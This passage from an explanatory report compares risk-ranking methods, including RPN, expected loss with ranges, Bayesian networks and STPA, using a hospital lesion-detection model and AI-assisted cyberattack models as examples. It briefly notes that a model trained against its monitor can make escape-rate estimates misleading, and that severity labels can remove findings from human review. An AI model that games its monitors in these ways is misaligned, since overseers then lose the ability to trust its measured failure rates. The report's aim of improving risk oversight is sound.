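Expected loss also requires putting a price on injury and death. Many people object to this in principle, and there are practical objections too. A hospital that counted only its own costs, such as compensation, would leave out most of what the patient loses. If it used lost earnings, a retired patient's death would count for less than a young worker's.

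The RPN's severity ratings of 9 and 4 already imply a ratio between the harm of a missed lesion and that of a false alarm, so a team that refuses to price them is still comparing them. The team can at least make the comparison openly, and it may not need dollars. On the original figures, it only has to decide whether a missed lesion is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

Analysts who use the criticality number keep severity as a separate label and rank failures only against others in the same severity category, so they don't have to put a value on each failure's harm. But they can't use it to work out how many false alarms matter as much as one missed lesion.

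Another option is to record different harms side by side. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who estimated how likely each level of harm was over five years. The severity levels covered ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and civil rights. The levels were awkward to align across areas. The researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss to $100 billion, but the "severe" level stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

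### Ranges in place of single figures

Xie's thesis analyzes a river turbine, but Xie had little data on it and so borrowed from wind turbines and used ranges for many of the probabilities. On one failure path, corrosion concentrates stress at one point in a blade, nobody detects the problem and the blade breaks. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives this path a probability of 0.09%, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.1%. Only the range for failed detection, 1% to 5%, looks wide, but together the ranges make the high estimate about twelve times the low one.

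The hospital could do the same. If it gives row A an occurrence rating of 3 to 9 and a detection rating of 4 to 10, the RPN runs from 108 to 810. If row B's detection rating is 4 or 5, its RPN runs from 112 to 140. The ranges overlap, but only 2 of the 49 possible combinations for row A score below 140, so row A, the missed lesion, nearly always ranks first.

Using ranges doesn't repair the multiplication, however. Emert and colleagues, who based their own comparison on RPNs, concede that the number is not reliably suited to setting priorities. It also hides most of the doubt. Converting the ratings to probabilities, with the earlier costs of $100,000 and $1,000, gives a very different picture:

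| Row | RPN | Undetected failures per million scans | Expected loss per million scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lesion missed | 108 to 810 | 5 to 50,000 | $500,000 to $5 billion |
| B: false alarm | 112 to 140 | 50 to 200 | $50,000 to $200,000 |

The upper figure for row A assumes that the model misses a lesion on 5% of scans and the radiologist never notices. This is extreme, but the ratings allow it because a detection rating of 10 can mean that failures are never detected. The RPN varies by a factor of 7.5, while the number of undetected misses varies by a factor of 10,000.

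Ranking ranges requires a rule, and *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) describes two. Under interval dominance, one option beats another only if its worst value is better than the other's best. When applied to expected losses, this rule ranks the missed lesion first, because its lowest expected loss of $500,000 is above the false alarm's highest of $200,000. It would not rank the two by RPN, because their RPN ranges overlap.

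The more cautious rule, Γ-maximin, chooses the action whose worst expected result is least bad. For a list of failures, this roughly means comparing the upper ends of the ranges, which also puts the missed lesion first. Ranking by worst case always produces an order, but it moves failures up the list when little is known about them, so a minor failure that nobody has studied could rank above a serious one with years of records. This makes the ranking more sensible for deciding what to investigate than for deciding what to fix.

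The data don't determine which rule to use. *Probability Bound Analysis* says the choice depends on how much ambiguity the decision-makers will accept and how cautious they want to be. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* gives the example of estimating the risk that an AI system leads a user to self-harm. A cautious regulator could use the upper end of the estimated range, and one that wanted to avoid unnecessary regulation could use the lower end.

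### Choosing the next test

A team can also rank risks by the value of learning more about them, looking first for the test most likely to change their order. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that risk models can guide testing this way by identifying the largest uncertainties and where further tests would have the greatest impact.

In the table above, the missed lesion ranks first for all values of O and D within their ranges, as long as it is more than 40 times as bad as a false alarm. If the hospital only wants to know the order, it should therefore examine how much worse a missed lesion is than a false alarm before it tests anything.

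If doctors and patients can narrow the ratio only to between 20 and 100, a test of the radiologist might settle the order of the rows. If the radiologist overlooked 5 of 60 known misses, the 95% range for the escape rate would start at about 2.8%. Row A would then produce at least 14 undetected misses per million scans and would rank first at any ratio above about 15.

A test can be worth paying for even if it can't change the order. Suppose the model's miss rate is known to be 0.05%, and the hospital thinks the radiologist is equally likely to overlook 1% or 20% of the misses. Undetected misses would cost $10,000 a year at 1% and $200,000 at 20%. A second reader would cost $60,000 a year and prevent half of the undetected misses.

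- With no further information, hiring the second reader saves $52,500 a year on average, which is less than the cost. The hospital wouldn't hire.
- If the hospital knew the true rate, it would hire only at 20%, where it would save $100,000 and come out $40,000 ahead.

There is a 50% chance of the 20% case, so knowing the rate is worth an average of $20,000 over the first year. Based on one year's savings alone, the hospital shouldn't pay more than that for a test, and a test that might give the wrong answer is worth less.

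### Combining expert estimates with test data

The table of paths for row A is a small event tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that an event tree starts with one event and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The first large-scale use of both was a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety in the US.

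In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should link causal scenarios like these to estimates of probability and harm. They say published estimates currently mostly cover only what a model can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill is only one input to a risk calculation, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and against whom.

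A Bayesian network can handle more complicated cases than a tree. It is a diagram in which arrows run between variables, usually from causes to effects, and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. In a network for the lesion model, "lesion is hard to see" could point to both "model misses it" and "radiologist overlooks it". This would represent the shared difficulty that makes the two checks less effective together than they appear separately.

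The network can also revise an expert's estimate when test results arrive. In the hospital example, escape rates of 1% and 20% were considered equally likely. The radiologist would have a 90% chance of catching all of 10 known misses at the lower rate and an 11% chance at the higher one. If the radiologist does catch all 10, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 11%, and the expected number of undetected misses falls from about 53 to 15 per million scans. If the radiologist overlooks 2 of the 10, the probability of the higher rate rises to about 99%, and the second reader becomes worth hiring.

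*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that such networks suit rare disasters because they don't require a history of catastrophic failures. Researchers who use them must also spell out what would have to be true for the disaster to happen. This is an advantage, but without that history the numbers still come from experts. The paper describes them as plausible ranges, not measured frequencies.

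### A worked model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built networks for nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each network calculates yearly damage from the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step.

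The network uses scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, to measure what AI can do. Nine security experts estimated how each factor in one ransomware scenario would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

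The researchers fitted a curve to each answer. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a curve whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A worksheet that records only an expert's best guess can understate the expected loss. Suppose an expert on the lesion model thinks 5 undetected misses per million scans is most likely, but that anything from 2 to 300 is possible. This formula gives a mean of about 54 misses and an expected loss of $5.4 million, about ten times the $500,000 calculated from the best guess alone.

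Finally, a computer drew values from the curves many times, using one expert's answers at a time, to produce a range for the total damage. This shows disagreement between experts that averaging their ratings would hide. It also preserves any expert's tendency to be optimistic or pessimistic about everything.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated more damage when attackers had the best AI available in late 2025 than when they had no AI. AI has become much better at hacking since then. The networks can be updated with a new benchmark score without another round of interviews, but only up to the hardest task for which the experts gave estimates.

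The experts' ranges were a mixed success. An expert whose estimates are far from the rest of the group's should probably be less certain, so the researchers measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges correlated with their distance from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value.

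To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because of these differences, the total increase in risk that the human experts predicted could be more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They also count only economic damage, although they note that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people.

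Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 experts, find no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Classical methods assume that engineers can identify most failure modes in advance, which is hard for a general-purpose system that can fail in ways that hide the error. A Bayesian network has the same limitation as a worksheet, because it assigns no probability to a failure path that nobody included.

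### Ranking an agent's failures without detection

Boston and colleagues keep more of the FMEA approach but change its risk factors to severity, probability and exposure. Exposure means how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. Severity has four levels, from catastrophic to negligible, which they adapted from a US military standard.

Leaving out detection makes sense for a scheme that ranks problems a monitor has already reported, but it makes the scheme unsuitable for row A. The list would include lesions that the model missed but somebody caught, and would omit the ones that harm patients.

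The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The system sent the 10,210 that counted as marginal to automated tracking and the 243 that counted as critical to people, which reduced the number of findings for human review by a factor of 43.

However, the experiment tested only part of the scheme. It sorted findings by severity alone, because a single system running on synthetic data gave no basis for estimating probability or exposure. Each monitor also came with a suggested severity, so the sorting depended heavily on labels that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Of the 243 critical findings, 220 came from the hidden files that had inflated the document count, which was a fault in the simulator rather than the agent. Excluding them leaves 23. The result shows that fixed severity labels can shorten a queue, but it does not show that the shorter queue contains the failures that matter most.

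### Constraints instead of probabilities

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, doesn't estimate probabilities at all. It looks for ways in which people and machines could control a system unsafely, even if every part works as designed. Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, describe four steps, which the hospital could apply as follows:

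1. Agree on the losses to prevent, such as a patient's disease going untreated.
2. Draw who controls what. The vendor updates the model, the hospital decides which scans it reads, and the radiologist signs the report.
3. Find control actions that would be unsafe. For example, the radiologist signs a clear report when the scan shows a lesion.
4. Find possible causes and write requirements that prevent or detect them. An unmarked scan looks the same whether the model found nothing or had never been tested on that scanner, so the software must label scans from untested scanners.

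The team can write that last requirement without knowing whether row A's occurrence rating is 3 or 9. It also covers scanners the hospital hasn't bought yet, for which no failure rate could exist.

Chen and colleagues report that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a complex system but has no established framework for prioritizing them. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, find a similar trade-off between FMEA and another system-level method, which simulates how faults spread. The simulation can reveal failures that arise from interactions, as when one electrical substation shuts down and its load overwhelms the neighbouring ones. FMEA tends to miss these interactions, but it produces a ranked list, which the simulation doesn't.

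To order the requirements, Chen and colleagues bring scores back. They first give each unsafe action a priority from 1 to 5, using the product of a severity score and a score for the controller's influence, together with expert judgement. Each requirement then gets a weighted score:

| Factor | Weight | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Type of remedy | 0.4 | It removes the cause entirely |
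| Existing regulation | 0.3 | No rule covers the problem yet |
| Cost | 0.15 | It is cheap |
| Time | 0.15 | It is quick |

A matrix combines the two results. The method favours remedies that remove the cause, which agrees with Huq and colleagues, who rank interlocks above training. The regulation factor is harder to defend. The method treats a cause as likely if no rule covers it and unlikely if one does, but a missing rule is weak evidence of how often the cause occurs.

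Chen and colleagues also vary the scores by 10% in repeated simulations and average the resulting ranks, which they say makes the ranking less subjective. The simulations show whether small changes in the scores would alter the order, but not whether the experts' scores were right. The method proved useful in a project with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric aircraft that take off vertically, where its findings went into an official publication on operating risks.

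A team could avoid most of this scoring by making some requirements compulsory. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. The hospital could require the label for untested scanners regardless of the estimated risk, and use expected loss to choose between remedies for false alarms. Touzet and colleagues warn that firm guarantees are hard to give for AI because its workings are opaque. A label based on the scanner type avoids this difficulty because ordinary software can apply it without relying on the model.

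### The schemes side by side

The entries on gaming in this table follow from how each scheme works, and not from experiments.

| Scheme | Inputs needed | Treatment of ignorance | Resistance to gaming | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPN or action priority | Three ratings per row | Hides it in a single rating | Low: one point can change the result | About 96 staff hours for a typical healthcare FMEA |
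| Criticality number | Measured failure rate, share of each failure mode, chance of harm | Falls back on five levels if data are missing | High if somebody else supplies the failure rate | Low once records exist |
| Expected loss | Probability and cost of every path | Hides it if each estimate is a single figure | Medium: a low price lowers the loss, but readers can see the price | About 120 to 640 staff hours |
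| Expected loss with ranges | Lowest and highest plausible values | Shows it, but the ranges may overlap | Medium to high if narrowing a range requires evidence | More than for single figures |
| Bayesian network | Causal diagram, expert estimates, test data | Shows it and updates it | Medium: the assumptions are open, but few people can check them | Weeks or months of expert time |
| Severity, probability and exposure | Monitor findings, how often they recur, how far they reach | Leaves out undetected failures | Low: a new label can take a finding out of human review | Low per finding after set-up |
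| STPA | Map of who controls what | Needs no probabilities, but can miss an interaction | Medium: there is no score to lower, but a team can write vague requirements | High: up to a few thousand requirements |

Training a model against its monitor can produce misleading results in any scheme that still uses the old escape rate, including expected loss. A team that scores with ranges can reset the upper limit of that rate to 100% after each round of training and keep it there until an audit supports a lower figure.
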